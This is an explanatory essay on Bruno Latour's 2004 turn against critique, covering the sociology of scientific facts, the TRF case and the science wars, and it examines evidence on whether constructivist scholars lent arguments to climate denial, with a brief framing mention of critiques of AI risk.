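# Latour's turn away from critique, climate denial and constructivist critiques of AI risk

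## What does it mean to say that a scientific fact is constructed?

Bruno Latour (1947–2022) was a French philosopher and sociologist who spent much of his career studying how scientists make facts. In a 2004 essay he asked whether arguments like his own had helped people who wanted to cast doubt on climate science, and readers have disagreed ever since about whether he was taking back his earlier work. He worked in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people produce scientific knowledge and technology, and under what conditions. Many STS scholars are constructivists of some kind, who hold that a scientific fact is the result of work by people, instruments and institutions. They disagree about whether this has any bearing on the fact's truth, and much of the argument about Latour is about that question.

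In 2004, Latour was worried about manufactured doubt, the uncertainty that interested parties promote beyond what the evidence warrants in order to delay regulation. In *Science studies, climate change and the prospects for constructivist critique*, the geographer David Demeritt (2006) described such a campaign in the United States. Conservative think tanks and industry-funded committees bypassed peer review and spent millions on advertising and newspaper editorials to present global warming as a hoax.

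A similar question now arises about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Harms that existing systems already cause are called present harms. Some scholars attribute concern about AI risk to narratives, funding or ideology, and companies that oppose regulation can use the same explanations.

### The symmetry principle

Sociologists of science used to concentrate on error. They blamed a scientist's mistakes on influences such as religion or ambition, but thought correct beliefs needed no explanation because the scientist had simply seen how things were. In 1976 David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, rejected this division and proposed what he called the strong programme. Freedman (2005) lists its four tenets: the sociologist looks for the causes of beliefs (causality), explains both true and false ones (impartiality), uses the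 same kinds of cause for both (the symmetry principle), and accepts that the method applies to sociology too (reflexivity).

Symmetry is a rule about explanation. Freedman stresses that the programme is descriptive and aims only to explain why people hold their beliefs. A sociologist who follows the rule may privately think one theory true and its rival false, as long as the explanation does not rely on that judgment. Symmetry therefore does not commit anyone to epistemic relativism, the view that no belief system is closer to the truth than another.

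### How TRF became a fact

In October 1975 Latour, who by his own account knew nothing about science, began two years of observation in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the English sociologist Steve Woolgar described the scientists much as an anthropologist would describe a tribe, and paid particular attention to what the scientists wrote.

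Latour and Woolgar sorted scientists' statements into five types. Type 1 is a conjecture, often offered in conversation or at the end of a paper. Type 2 is a claim accompanied by remarks on how good the evidence is. Type 3 has only a lighter qualification, such as a reference or a note that the claim is generally assumed. Type 4 is the textbook sentence, which asserts a relation between two things without qualification. Type 5 is so obvious to everyone present that nobody states it. Latour and Woolgar call the qualifying remarks "modalities". Writing that a hormone's structure "was reported to be X" is different from writing that it "is X", and on their account a scientist's daily work consists largely of getting colleagues to move from the first to the second. They admit that the scale is rough, since a reference can make a claim look weaker or stronger depending on the context.

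Their main case is thyrotropin releasing factor (TRF). This substance from the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, makes the pituitary gland release the hormone thyrotropin. In 1962 specialists broadly agreed that the brain controlled thyrotropin, but some doubted that there was any new substance to find. Guillemin set out to determine TRF's chemical structure. In a 1963 review he laid down fourteen conditions that anyone claiming a new releasing factor would have to meet. Meeting them required expensive equipment and, as it turned out, millions of animal brains.

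One casualty was a Japanese researcher, Schibuzawa, who had already announced that he had isolated TRF and had published its amino acid composition. Critics went through his papers word by word, he published nothing more after 1962, and he left research. About ten years later, others proved all his claims except the composition. Latour and Woolgar apply the principle of symmetry, explaining his failure and Guillemin's success by the same cause, a change in what the field accepted as proof. Guillemin was harsher and doubted that Schibuzawa had ever seen the substance he described. Schibuzawa's error somewhat supports that doubt, because nobody could have guessed the composition without a pure sample.

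In the laboratory, TRF began as a difference between two curves. The researchers ran a biological test to get a baseline, ran it again on a purified extract, and laid one curve over the other. Where the curves differed, they reported a "fraction with TRF-like activity". When the difference reappeared in repeated tests, and further tests ruled out known hormones such as oxytocin, they began to settle on the name TRF.

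Everyone had assumed that TRF was a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. But by 1966 Guillemin's group had tried many enzymes that break up peptides, and none had destroyed the extract's activity, so the group suggested that TRF might be something else. Guillemin's rival Andrew Schally had found three amino acids in his own sample, in equal proportions, but they accounted for only 30% of its weight. Schally ordered synthetic compounds containing the three in every order, found that none was active, and concluded that the rest of the molecule must be essential. Latour and Woolgar think he would have found the structure in 1966 if he had not believed Guillemin.

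By January 1969 the funding agencies were threatening to withdraw, and summoned the researchers to a meeting in Tucson. There Guillemin's chemist, Burgus, reported on a purer sample in which the same three amino acids made up 80% of the weight, so TRF was probably a peptide after all. Burgus then tested all six possible sequences of the three and, like Schally, found none of them active. Schally had concluded that TRF was not a peptide, but Burgus concluded that one end of the chain needed chemical modification. After the modification, exactly one of the six sequences was active.

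A further change brought the synthetic compound very close to the natural one. Burgus still saw slight differences, and in July the group wrote that the two were not the same. Around September he got natural TRF into a mass spectrometer, which identifies a molecule from the masses of its fragments, and obtained a spectrum that nobody in the field could interpret as significantly different from the synthetic one. Researchers stopped writing that TRF was "similar to" Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2 and began writing that it *was* Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2. Laboratories that had never followed the dispute could now order it from a chemical company and use it as a tool. Papers on the isolation of TRF collected 870 citations between 1970 and 1975, and almost 80% of them went to eight papers from the final year or so of the race. The other papers, which included the mistakes made along the way, were largely forgotten.

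Latour and Woolgar call this last step "splitting and inversion". During a dispute there is only a statement, which some people attack and others defend. When the dispute ends, people begin to speak of both the statement and the object it describes. They then reverse the order of events, treating the object as the reason for the statement and TRF as something that was there all along.

The story is good evidence that scientists have to interpret experimental results. Two competent groups drew opposite conclusions from the same negative test, and each had reasons. It is much weaker evidence against the ordinary view that TRF had its structure before anyone knew it. One modified sequence in six produced a response, and that result was not negotiated. Latour and Woolgar rule out the ordinary explanation in advance as a "methodological precaution", because scientists in the middle of a dispute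 cannot appeal to the answer and so, they argue, the sociologist should not either. They insist that facts are real and that they are not denying reality. Yet they also write that the substance "is identical with perceived differences between curves", and that scientists' statements match external things because "they are the same thing". For the second edition, in 1986, they removed the word "social" from the subtitle, *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*, but kept those sentences.

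### Four senses of "construction"

Part of the trouble is the word "constructed", which Demeritt thinks people use too loosely. He distinguishes four senses, and a climate finding he discusses at length shows how much they differ. The finding is that the late twentieth century was unusually warm in the northern hemisphere compared with the past thousand years. Michael Mann and his colleagues published it in the late 1990s as a graph that people soon called the "hockey stick", after its long, fairly flat handle and sharp upturn at the end.

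The first sense is the construction of social reality. Demeritt's example is gender, meaning the conventions a society attaches to sexual difference, as opposed to sex itself. Societies attach conventions to global warming too. Under international emissions trading, for example, a tonne of greenhouse gas from luxury consumption in a rich country counts the same as a tonne from subsistence farming in a poor one. Many developing countries object to this equivalence, and governments could change it because it exists only by agreement.

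People also construct scientific institutions. Physics and the study of past climates each became a separate discipline at some point in history. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess climate research for them, and somebody had to decide how it would work. The graph might have come decades later, or not at all, if these institutions had been different.

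The third kind of construction is that of knowledge and standards of proof. There are no direct measurements of hemispheric temperature from the year 1200, so Mann's team estimated it from tree rings, ice cores, sediments and corals. They calibrated these records against others and combined the local series into a single average with a margin of error. Each step required judgements that other researchers could contest. The critics Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas used some of the same records to deny that recent warmth was unprecedented, in a study that the American Petroleum Institute helped to fund. Mann answered that such work failed to separate records of moisture from records of temperature, and that it mistook regional swings, which tend to cancel out, for hemispheric changes. As with TRF, the two sides disagreed partly about what counted as a proper test.

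In the fourth sense, objective reality itself is constructed. This is the idealist claim that gravity is real because people believe in it. For the hockey stick, it would mean that the hemisphere warmed because scientists came to believe it had.

Only the fourth sense makes the warming depend on belief. Someone who accepts the other three can say that the graph is entirely a human product and that glaciers would have melted even if nobody had drawn it. A mistake in Mann's statistics would be a reason to trust the graph less, but it would not change the temperature.

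Latour did not always keep the third and fourth senses apart. Latour (1996) discussed the diagnosis that the pharaoh Ramses II had died of tuberculosis, and asked how a bacillus that Robert Koch discovered in 1882 could have killed him. He wrote that the diagnosis should seem as anachronistic to us as death by machine gun. Part of his point is modest, and he and Woolgar had already made it about another hormone. Nobody can establish such a thing about a particular body without laboratory tests. But ancient Egypt had no machine guns, so the comparison also suggests that it had no bacillus, and the same reasoning would imply that the hemisphere had no average temperature in 1200.

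### The science wars

Passages like these made Latour a target in the "science wars" of the 1990s, when scientists and scholars in the humanities and social sciences argued over whether the scholars were denying that science discovers anything. About a decade after *Laboratory Life* appeared, *Latour's Prosaic Science*, an article by a philosopher, already placed him among the "anti-realists" who think that "facts are made by us". The biologist Paul Gross and the mathematician Norman Levitt widened the attack in 1994 with *Higher Superstition*, a book against what they called the academic left.

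Gross and Levitt gave the example of colleagues in a windowless room who argue about whether it is raining, then go outside and find puddles and falling drops. On Latour's principles, they said, the rain would be a social construction. The example counts against the rule that reality may never explain how a dispute ends, because the rain ends this one. It is less fair to the study of TRF, where the researchers could not check by direct observation and disagreed about what their instruments showed. The historian Norton Wise, reviewing the book, complained that Gross and Levitt had misunderstood constructivism and were incompetent at history themselves.

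*Higher Superstition* inspired the physicist Alan Sokal to submit a parody of constructivist writing about physics to *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal that did not use peer review. The editors published it in 1996 as a serious article, and Sokal then announced the hoax. It showed how little the editors had checked, but it did not test a study like Latour and Woolgar's. Sokal also invited anyone who believed that the laws of physics were mere social conventions to try transgressing them from the window of his twenty-first-floor apartment. The joke works against only the fourth sense of construction, and Demeritt complains that Sokal conflated different senses.

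Sokal also had a political objection. He was on the left himself and thought that epistemic relativism was undermining the left's criticism of society. He said that theorising about the social construction of reality would not help anyone to "devise strategies for preventing global warming". Eight years later Latour, who was on the other side of the dispute, also used global warming as an example.

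## What worried Latour about critique?

Latour gave a lecture at Stanford on 7 April 2003, a few weeks after the United States invaded Iraq, and published it the following winter as *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004). He compared academics who practised critique to generals who prepare for the previous war. Critique, as he used the word, meant explaining a belief by hidden causes, such as power or interests, in order to weaken it. He thought scholars were still training students to attack people's excessive trust in facts when excessive distrust had become the greater danger. He did not claim to have proved this, and described his evidence as "not exactly facts, but rather tiny cues, nagging doubts, disturbing telltale signs".

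### The Luntz memo

Latour found the first sign in a *New York Times* editorial of 15 March 2003, which quoted a memo by the Republican pollster Frank Luntz. Luntz admitted that "the scientific debate is closing against us". He warned that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to think that scientists had settled the matter, so he advised politicians to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue".

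The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation in Washington, had obtained the memo. The group described it as sixteen pages from a briefing book for lobbyists and Republican politicians, in a note that Mokray (2003) forwarded to a mailing list in *Republican Environmental Spin Points*. The *Times* had shortened one sentence from the memo. According to CorpWatch's *USA*, a reprint of a *Guardian* report, Luntz wrote that the debate was closing "but not yet closed", and that there was "still a window of opportunity to challenge the science".

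The *Guardian* dated the memo to 2002. In Frontline's *Frank Luntz*, a November 2006 interview, Luntz confirmed that he had written the advice about scientific certainty, but said that the document came mainly from 1997 and 1998 and that the science was uncertain then. He cannot have finished it in those years, because it also discusses how George W. Bush handled arsenic limits in drinking water during his first year as president. The climate passage may be older than the rest. Even so, Luntz wrote that the debate was closing against his own side, so he had a fair idea of where the evidence pointed. He told Frontline that he would no longer include the passage. *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (Luntz, 2019), given to a committee of Senate Democrats, listed rising seas and melting ice caps and added, "It's happening."

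The memo disturbed Latour because its argument resembled his own. He too had spent years pointing out the lack of certainty in how scientists construct facts, and had made it a "primary issue". He wrote that he had not exactly meant to fool the public by obscuring a settled argument, then added, "or did I?" He wanted to believe that he had been freeing people from claims accepted too early as facts of nature. Now he saw "dangerous extremists" using "the very same argument of social construction" to destroy evidence that could save lives. He considered the reassuring answer that bad people will use any weapon, whether facts or social construction, but he still questioned his own side. He asked why it burned his tongue to say that global warming is a fact whether people like it or not.

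Luntz's advice does resemble something in Latour's earlier work. In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar described how a claim loses its qualifiers on the way to becoming a fact. The claim that human activity was warming the climate was losing its qualifiers, and Luntz wanted politicians to keep putting them back. But Latour and Woolgar did not try to keep the dispute over TRF open, and they reported that it closed. Luntz's advice also doesn't depend on any theory of how people make facts. In the passage he confirmed to Frontline, he told politicians to stress uncertainty and also to "defer to scientists and other experts in the field". Someone with a traditional belief in scientific method could give the same advice. Latour assumed that the extremists' argument was the constructivists' own, but the editorial does not establish that.

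### Critics and conspiracy theorists

Most of Latour's other signs came from the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks. A French bestseller claimed that no plane had hit the Pentagon. In Latour's village, a neighbour looked down on him as naive for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States. The neighbour thought it obvious that the CIA and the Israeli secret service had done it. Latour remarked that university professors used to look down on villagers for believing too much, and that villagers now looked down on professors for the same reason.

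Latour thought he recognised the neighbour's way of reasoning. A conspiracy theorist begins by disbelieving whatever people say about their own motives and actions, then replaces the ordinary account with one about powerful agents who act in secret and never make mistakes. Latour saw the same two steps in a popular, teachable kind of social critique. Academics name grander causes, such as society, capitalism or discourse (roughly, the ways of speaking that determine what people can say and think about a subject), while conspiracy theorists prefer a small group of greedy people. He called conspiracy theories an "absurd deformation" of scholars' arguments, but said that the weapons were still the scholars' own.

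Latour's main academic example was Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist who explained people's tastes and ambitions by their position in society. Latour specified that he meant a "too quick reading" of Bourdieu. He was less careful with the philosopher Jean Baudrillard, whom he reported as claiming that the Twin Towers had destroyed themselves, so to speak, because the nihilism of capitalism had undermined them. Sassower (2022), in *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, thinks this attack is fair only if "social construction" means complete fabrication. Otherwise, Sassower calls it a "cheap shot" that helps the people Latour was denouncing.

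The comparison also proves less than it seems to, because many true explanations have the same two steps. In his own account of the climate debate, Latour disbelieved the apparent scientific controversy and called it "artificially maintained" by people whom the public could not see. Evidence showed that he was right. A campaigning group had the memo, and the memo's author later acknowledged the advice. Hidden causes are a problem when somebody supplies them without looking for evidence. Latour came close to saying so when he complained about explanations "resorting automatically to power, society, discourse".

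### The fairy position and the fact position

Latour then tried to show how critique becomes automatic. He argued that critics allow an object only two positions. In the "fairy position", the object does nothing, and its believers merely project their wishes onto it. He compared this to how religious reformers treated idols, which had mouths but could not speak. In the "fact position", the object is so powerful that it determines what people do without their knowing it. Economic structures, social class and genes can occupy this position, as long as nobody asks how researchers established them.

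Latour listed sport among the things that critics treat as projections. Suppose a woman says that her football club makes her travel across the country in the rain and ruins her week when it loses. A critic taking the fairy position replies that the club is a badge, a stadium and some employees who would play for a rival if it paid them more, and that it has no power over anybody. The critic says the supporters want to belong to something and have projected this wish onto the badge.

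Suppose she accepts this and says that the supporters make the club what it is, and that she freely chooses to be one of them. The critic now moves to the fact position and tells her that she is not free at all. Her class and upbringing settled long ago that she would spend her Saturdays at a football ground rather than the opera, and an entertainment industry makes money out of it. The critic attributed the power to her when she said the club had it, and to society when she claimed it for herself. She has no third answer, so the critic is, as Latour put it, "always right".

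The two replies are inconsistent. If people only project power onto things, sociologists may have projected it onto class. And if class can shape a person without her noticing, a football club may be able to as well. The critic avoids this difficulty by keeping two lists. Religion, popular culture and politics go on the list of projections, the list of causes comes from sociology, economics or genetics, and nothing appears on both. Latour added that critics exempt whatever they love from critique. A critic who watches birds at the weekend thinks the birds are real and worth watching. Latour called the same person an "antifetishist" about the first list, a "positivist" about the second and a "realist" about the birds.

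This complaint draws partly on Bloor's rules of symmetry and reflexivity, and the critic at the football ground breaks both. Latour also thought that always winning had harmed critics. Nobody wants to see the things they care about treated this way, and he suggested that this was why the humanities had "lost the hearts of their fellow citizens".

Anyone can use the two moves, including people outside academia and the left. Without examining any temperature records, an oil lobbyist could say that environmentalists project their dislike of industry onto the weather, and then that climate scientists follow the grant money, whatever they believe about their own motives.

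### What Latour thought he had got wrong

Latour believed that people in his own field had discovered the limits of this method by accident. He wrote that they had first tried the critics' tools on science, where the tools failed. It is easy to take the fairy position on a UFO and call it a projection, but much harder with gravitation or a neurotransmitter. Guillemin's group could not have changed which version of TRF worked by wishing. Yet somebody who had spent two years watching researchers establish such things could not take the fact position either and treat them as unquestionable causes.

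From this Latour concluded that science studies had never really given a social explanation of facts, and that readers had confused it with what other social scientists did. He said he could not blame them. Even a careful reader of *Laboratory Life*, with its original subtitle, could take it as debunking.

Latour admitted to one mistake, which was believing that the only efficient way to criticise facts was to move away from them, towards "the conditions that made them possible". He traced this habit to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what must be in place before anyone can know objects at all. Critics had replaced Kant's answer, the structure of the mind, with institutions, instruments and interests. Latour thought that in doing so they had accepted without question the usual idea of a matter of fact, a claim presented as settled and independent of whoever established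 it. If a real fact doesn't depend on anyone, every institution a critic finds behind it makes it look less real. Latour said that he and his colleagues had wanted to add reality to scientific objects but had always seemed to take some away.

The hockey stick graph can illustrate the difference between moving away from a fact and moving closer to it. A critic who moves away writes about who paid the researchers and what governments wanted from the IPCC. Readers then trust the graph less, although they have learned nothing about temperature. A critic who moves closer describes the funding and institutions together with the tree rings, ice cores and calibrations, as the things that support the finding. Readers might still trust the graph less, but for a reason that bears on the warming. Latour called an object described in this fuller way a "matter of concern".

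Latour wrote that he was "not trying to reverse course", and he denied that he regretted his work or would stop being a constructivist. He compared himself to a good officer who from time to time checks old equipment against new threats. Such a check, he wrote, did not mean "that we were wrong, but simply that history changes quickly".

These statements are hard to reconcile. If history had changed, moving away from facts may have been good practice in 1979 and bad practice in 2003. But if critics had misunderstood what facts are, they were already wrong in 1979, regardless of what oil companies did. Latour said that history had changed and, within a page, wrote of "the mistake I made". Readers can therefore quote him as either adjusting his tactics or admitting an error.

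### Is the model fair to critics?

Latour estimated that his diagrams covered 90 percent of contemporary critique, but he did not test them on any particular text. *Has Critique Run Out of Steam?* supplies some of the missing examples, although the German sociologist Keller wrote it to defend the work Latour was attacking. Keller practises discourse research, which studies how societies produce knowledge and decide what counts as true. He describes critical discourse analysis, a school whose members set out to unmask ideology in everyday and political language. When a politician claims to speak for the people, such an analyst may "reveal" that he speaks for the ruling capitalist class. Keller is also impatient with much of the research that borrows Michel Foucault's ideas about government. He says it often ends by identifying "neoliberal governmentality" or "biopower" in its material, which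 only sorts things into categories the researcher already had. He quotes the cultural theorist Lawrence Grossberg, who complained that in such work "one inevitably finds what one looks for".

This is very close to Latour's critic who is always right. But Keller blames the ready-made theory, and he does not think all critique relies on one. He points out that Foucault's own historical studies of madness, punishment and sexuality traced how particular arrangements of knowledge and power came about, and that Foucault did not know in advance what he would find. Keller also mentions the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Asylums* described life inside psychiatric institutions. Goffman did not label his research "critical", but Keller counts it among the works that had far-reaching critical effects.

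Keller takes Latour to be saying that critique has failed because it succeeded, since everybody now knows that facts and institutions have a history and could have been different. Latour did joke that critique, like the computer, had once filled whole rooms and now cost next to nothing. Keller replies that people still present the current state of things as the only possible one, and that each case has its own history, which somebody has to research. This seems right, because a villager who suspects everything has not learned how any particular hospital, law or graph came about. Keller adds that Latour needs such research himself, because without it a matter of concern seems to appear from nowhere.

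Sassower's objection is more personal. Latour uses words like "fetishism" and "projection" about critics while keeping a "bird's eye view" for himself, and Sassower asks whether he is the analyst or the patient. Latour does treat critics the way critics treat believers when he tells them that they are not really exposing power but enjoying a "euphoric drug". Sassower also notices that Latour only sometimes includes himself in his "we". The objection is fair, but it does not make Latour's diagnosis of critics false. If anything, it suggests that unmasking is hard to give up, even for someone who has just explained what is wrong with it.

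The model best describes a bad habit, that of a critic who knows the answer before starting. It fits badly where a researcher could have found a different answer. Latour's diagrams do not separate these cases, and the distinction matters for his proposal that critics offer people "arenas in which to gather" around a disputed thing. Keller objects that people do not come to such a meeting with equal means of producing evidence or being heard. Luntz told Frontline that he had spent many sleepless nights reviewing focus group tapes to find out which words would work. The politicians he had briefed would be at the meeting too, and the other participants would need someone to tell them where the politicians' words came from.

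## Did climate denialists take their arguments from constructivists?

Latour believed that extremists were using the constructivists' own argument, but he did not ask where they had found it. The extremists could have arrived at it independently. Several constructivists published arguments against climate science in the 1990s, but there is much less evidence that climate denialists learned anything from them.

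The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looked for such evidence in a literature search published in 2020. He searched in English, German, French, Spanish and the Scandinavian languages, and included writing from outside universities that drew on academic work. He focused on academics he called epistemic relativists. He applied this label to social constructivists, postmodernists, followers of the strong programme and much of STS, though some of them would reject it.

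Hansson distinguished three grades of evidence. The weakest is that relativists published arguments a denialist could use. The evidence is stronger if relativists supported denial themselves, or if denialists acknowledged using relativists' work or asked for their help.

### Arguments that a denialist could use

Hansson found arguments that climate denialists could use throughout the constructivist literature from the 1970s onwards. Barry Barnes, who founded the strong programme with Bloor, wrote in 1974 that nobody can objectively rank belief systems by how close they come to reality. Two years later Bloor wrote that the programme "rests on a form of relativism". Both founders went further than the symmetry principle required.

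In a 1992 article in an STS journal, Hans Radder used the hole in the ozone layer to show where constructivism could lead. If the hole is identical to what people say about it, it will disappear when they stop talking about it, even if they keep using the same aerosols. By the same reasoning, global warming would end if people stopped talking about it.

Symmetry can help a denialist even without relativism. Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin, who studied scientific controversies, observed in 1990 that treating both sides alike is almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility. The two sides of the American climate dispute had very unequal credibility. Opponents of climate policy relied on about ten scientists for their authority, while several thousand wrote or reviewed the IPCC's reports, according to Lahsen's *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*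 (2005). A sociologist who describes these as two groups with interests and rhetorical strategies makes the ten look stronger than they were.

None of this shows that any denialist read a constructivist. Defenders of constructivism say that critics misrepresent it, because constructivists hardly ever conclude that environmental problems are unreal. Hansson checked this claim and was surprised by how many constructivists had written against climate science.

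### Buttel and Taylor

Frederick Buttel was a leading American environmental sociologist. Between 1990 and 1992 he published three papers on climate change with various colleagues, including Peter Taylor. He and his co-authors acknowledged a scientific consensus on the greenhouse effect, but they wrote that it "has raced ahead of the quality and quantity of scientific data". They thought other sociologists had accepted global warming too readily and moved on too soon to the question of how to reduce it.

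Buttel and his colleagues then asked why so many people believed in global warming, and offered several explanations. The decline of the traditional working class had left a political vacuum, which green movements were filling. Some energy companies would profit if governments taxed or regulated coal out of the market. Global warming also gave environmentalists a single reason for everything they already wanted, such as saving energy, protecting rainforests and controlling industrial pollution. Buttel and his colleagues called the environmentalists' position a "noble lie". As Hansson points out, they did not consider that people might have believed in global warming because the evidence was good.

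They drew their doubts about the science from a 1989 report by the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and from individual contrarians such as the climatologist Reid Bryson, whom they credited with purely scientific grounds for his view. This breaks the symmetry principle, since they gave social causes only for his opponents' view. In this case constructivists also borrowed their doubts from a think tank, the reverse of the borrowing Latour feared.

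Buttel and Taylor also made a political argument. They thought that talk of a global problem emphasised the interests all people share and drew attention away from conflicts between rich and poor. Critics of development projects in poor countries used to object that the benefits went to a few people. Buttel and his colleagues complained that opponents now invoked the greenhouse effect and the rainforest instead.

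This argument does not depend on doubting the warming, and Taylor later made it while expressing little doubt. Taylor (1997), in *How do we know we have global environmental problems*, said he was not assessing how reliable the science was or how severe the problems were. He asked readers to imagine two countries with equal amounts of farmland and equal populations, both growing at 3% a year. In one, people own roughly equal amounts of land. In the other, 2% of the people own 60% of the land, and the poorest 70% own 2%. By his calculation, all of the poorest 70% in the unequal country will be malnourished five generations before anyone in the equal country is. Because hungry peasants live in the same villages as their landlords, a model that adds up the world's people and resources cannot show this difference.

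Taylor used his example to criticize *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s computer study that predicted a collapse of the world's population and economy, but he extended the criticism to climate research. He complained that most of the money went into improving climate models, when governments could also learn from how well different institutions had coped with past droughts, storms and floods. Hansson quotes his remark that scientists know there are global problems because they do not know that most people have no problems of a global nature. In the essay, this remark sums up Taylor's point that people usually experience environmental problems through local arrangements, such as who owns the land, though on its own it sounds like denial.

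Buttel changed his position sooner. In 1992 he and Taylor wrote that global environmental change was at least as much a matter of social construction and politics as of biophysical reality. A year later, in a short essay for the newsletter of the American Sociological Association's environmental section, he called it mainly a biophysical reality and wrote that no sociological dissection of environmental beliefs "will or should change the reality of global environmental problems". Hansson reads the essay as a retraction, though Buttel did not call it one. The retraction was incomplete, because the revised version of the paper that Buttel and Taylor published in 1994 kept the old sentence.

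Buttel and Taylor do not seem to have been close to the industry. In 1992 they thought companies were putting up little opposition to climate policy, and suggested this was because companies saw business opportunities in it. But Lahsen describes an advertising campaign that began in 1991, when electric utilities, coal companies and manufacturers set up the Information Council for the Environment to oppose energy taxes and limits on emissions. Buttel and Taylor were casting doubt on climate science at the same time as the coal companies, apparently without noticing what the companies were doing.

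### Wynne

The sociologist Brian Wynne was much more aware of the politics. In a series of papers between 1994 and 1996, he criticised the computer models the IPCC relied on. They descended from weather forecasting models, which could forecast about twelve days ahead at most, and scientists were now using them to make predictions for thirty or forty years. Wynne thought scientists might be presenting as a discovery something the culture of modelling had settled in advance. Demeritt quotes his view that climate prediction and global management supported each other. Models that showed smooth, predictable changes suited governments that wanted to control the climate with a single policy, and those governments had reason to trust the models.

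Wynne acknowledged that this analysis could contribute to a "political demolition" of the case for international limits on greenhouse gases. He did not want to side with the fossil fuel lobby, and he rejected the claim that environmental threats "do not really exist" because scientists have socially constructed them. He thought governments should find other reasons to act. In his view, many policies that would reduce warming were worth having anyway on social, moral or economic grounds, and a more precautionary government would not wait for reliable predictions.

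Hansson objects that these other reasons are weaker than they look. If a government has two reasons for a measure and drops one, the measure becomes less urgent. People also give lower priority to threats they consider uncertain. Wynne also suggested that the oil and coal industries might be on the side of the world's poorest people, who might not want rich countries to impose costly controls on them for the sake of such a distant threat.

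By 2010 Wynne had a higher opinion of climate models. He wrote that they were very different from weather forecasting, and that the IPCC might be seriously understating the problem. He also said that constructivist work on climate science had never been about straightforward denial. Hansson contrasts this with Wynne's statement in 1996 that his analysis did "entail questioning the scientific knowledge involved". The two statements are compatible, since someone can question how scientists know a thing without denying it. But in 1995 Wynne and Simon Shackley had added "if it exists" to a mention of human-caused climate change, which goes a little further than questioning the method. Wynne was not a denialist, but his case suggests that constructivists produced arguments that denialists could use, and that at least one constructivist knew this.

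### Wildavsky and Fuller

The clearest case of actual support is Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist. In 1982 he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas published a theory that people choose which dangers to fear to support their preferred way of life. Ten years later he wrote the introduction to a book against climate science by Robert Balling, and called global warming an "environmental scare". Balling was one of three scientists whom the Information Council for the Environment had enlisted. Wildavsky also sat on the board of the Science and Environmental Policy Project, which the climate contrarian Fred Singer had founded. In a book published in 1995, after his death, Wildavsky argued against global warming from temperature records for the United States, which covers 1.9% of the earth's surface.

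It is unclear whether Wildavsky got any of this from his theory. Three cultural theorists, as the followers of Douglas and Wildavsky call themselves, replied to Hansson in 2022 and blamed Wildavsky's libertarian politics. They pointed out that in the 1995 book he had called such theories "out of place in determining risk consequences". But on the same page he used the theory to explain why people worried about the environment, and concluded that egalitarians who wanted to weaken corporate capitalism were leading the attack on technology. He used the theory to explain away people who thought the climate was not safe, which is critique in Latour's sense, but he did not use it to prove that the climate was safe.

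The cultural theorists also defended Douglas. In a 2003 paper with two of them, she had declined to assume that "one group's predictions are inherently more rational or accurate than another's". The theorists said these words referred to different views on policy. Hansson answered by quoting the end of the paper, where the words follow a question about whether global warming endangers the world's future, and where Douglas and her co-authors say they do not have the answer. His reading fits the passage better, but he is too quick to count it as denial, because declining to judge how dangerous the warming is differs from denying that it is happening. He added that he had never claimed cultural theory leads to denial, and that he and his critics agreed on the need to cut emissions.

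The sociologist Steve Fuller is unusual in having kept up the criticism in recent years. He thinks that the climate scientists' emails made public in 2009, in the Climategate affair, show how scientists manufacture a consensus. He also welcomes the association with climate change deniers that embarrassed Wynne. In 2017 he wrote that deniers were "actually helping STS" because they showed that its core insights worked for people with quite different politics. His comments are useful evidence that the two groups' arguments are alike, but he does not show that the deniers had read any STS.

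### How many constructivists, and why they stopped

These cases are strong evidence that some constructivists supported denial or came close to it, because they published these views under their own names. It is harder to say how typical they were, since Hansson collected examples without estimating what share of the field they represented. He cites two sociologists, Riley Dunlap and William Catton, who wrote in 1994 that most of the few American environmental sociologists then working on global change heavily emphasized social construction. Others mostly ignored the subject. Hansson found only one brief discussion of climate change in the 820 pages of a 1995 handbook of STS. It cited an article about the sun's influence on the climate and left out the research that had answered it three years earlier.

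Most of this criticism had ended by the late 1990s. Hansson suspects that constructivists stopped because they disliked being on the same side as the oil companies, whose campaign became much more visible in those years. In 2010, Reiner Grundmann and Nico Stehr, two sociologists sympathetic to constructivism, similarly suggested that science studies scholars avoided the topic because they did not want to help sceptics.

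Hansson considers whether the evidence changed their minds, but dismisses this too quickly on the grounds that scientists had already reached a consensus by 1988. In its 1995 assessment, the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, so scientists were now saying they could detect an effect as well as predict one. The assessment came too late to explain Buttel's 1993 essay, but it may have affected others.

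### Did denialists ask for help?

The evidence that denialists borrowed from constructivists is thin. The best testimony about companies comes from Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar who works on science and law. In 1996 she reported that several companies had approached her as an expert. One was a defendant in a lawsuit over the discharge of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Manufacturers of alcoholic drinks wanted relief from federal regulations, and asbestos manufacturers wanted to avoid paying to remove asbestos from public buildings. They all wanted her to help them resist the other side's claims to scientific credibility, rather than to support a particular scientific claim, and she gave them no such help.

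Jasanoff's report shows that companies saw a use for constructivism, because a scholar who could describe the judgements and negotiations behind a scientific finding might make a good witness against it. But none of these cases concerned the climate, and in each the company had a reason to dispute the evidence before it approached her. Jasanoff also said that toxicologists working for companies had quoted her to argue against strict chemical regulation, a position she did not support.

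Borrowing is better documented in the intelligent design movement. Phillip Johnson, one of its founders, named the strong programme among his tools against the theory of evolution. Hansson found no equally clear acknowledgement by a climate denialist, apart from Wildavsky's use of his own theory. He notes that companies could have approached scholars without leaving a public record.

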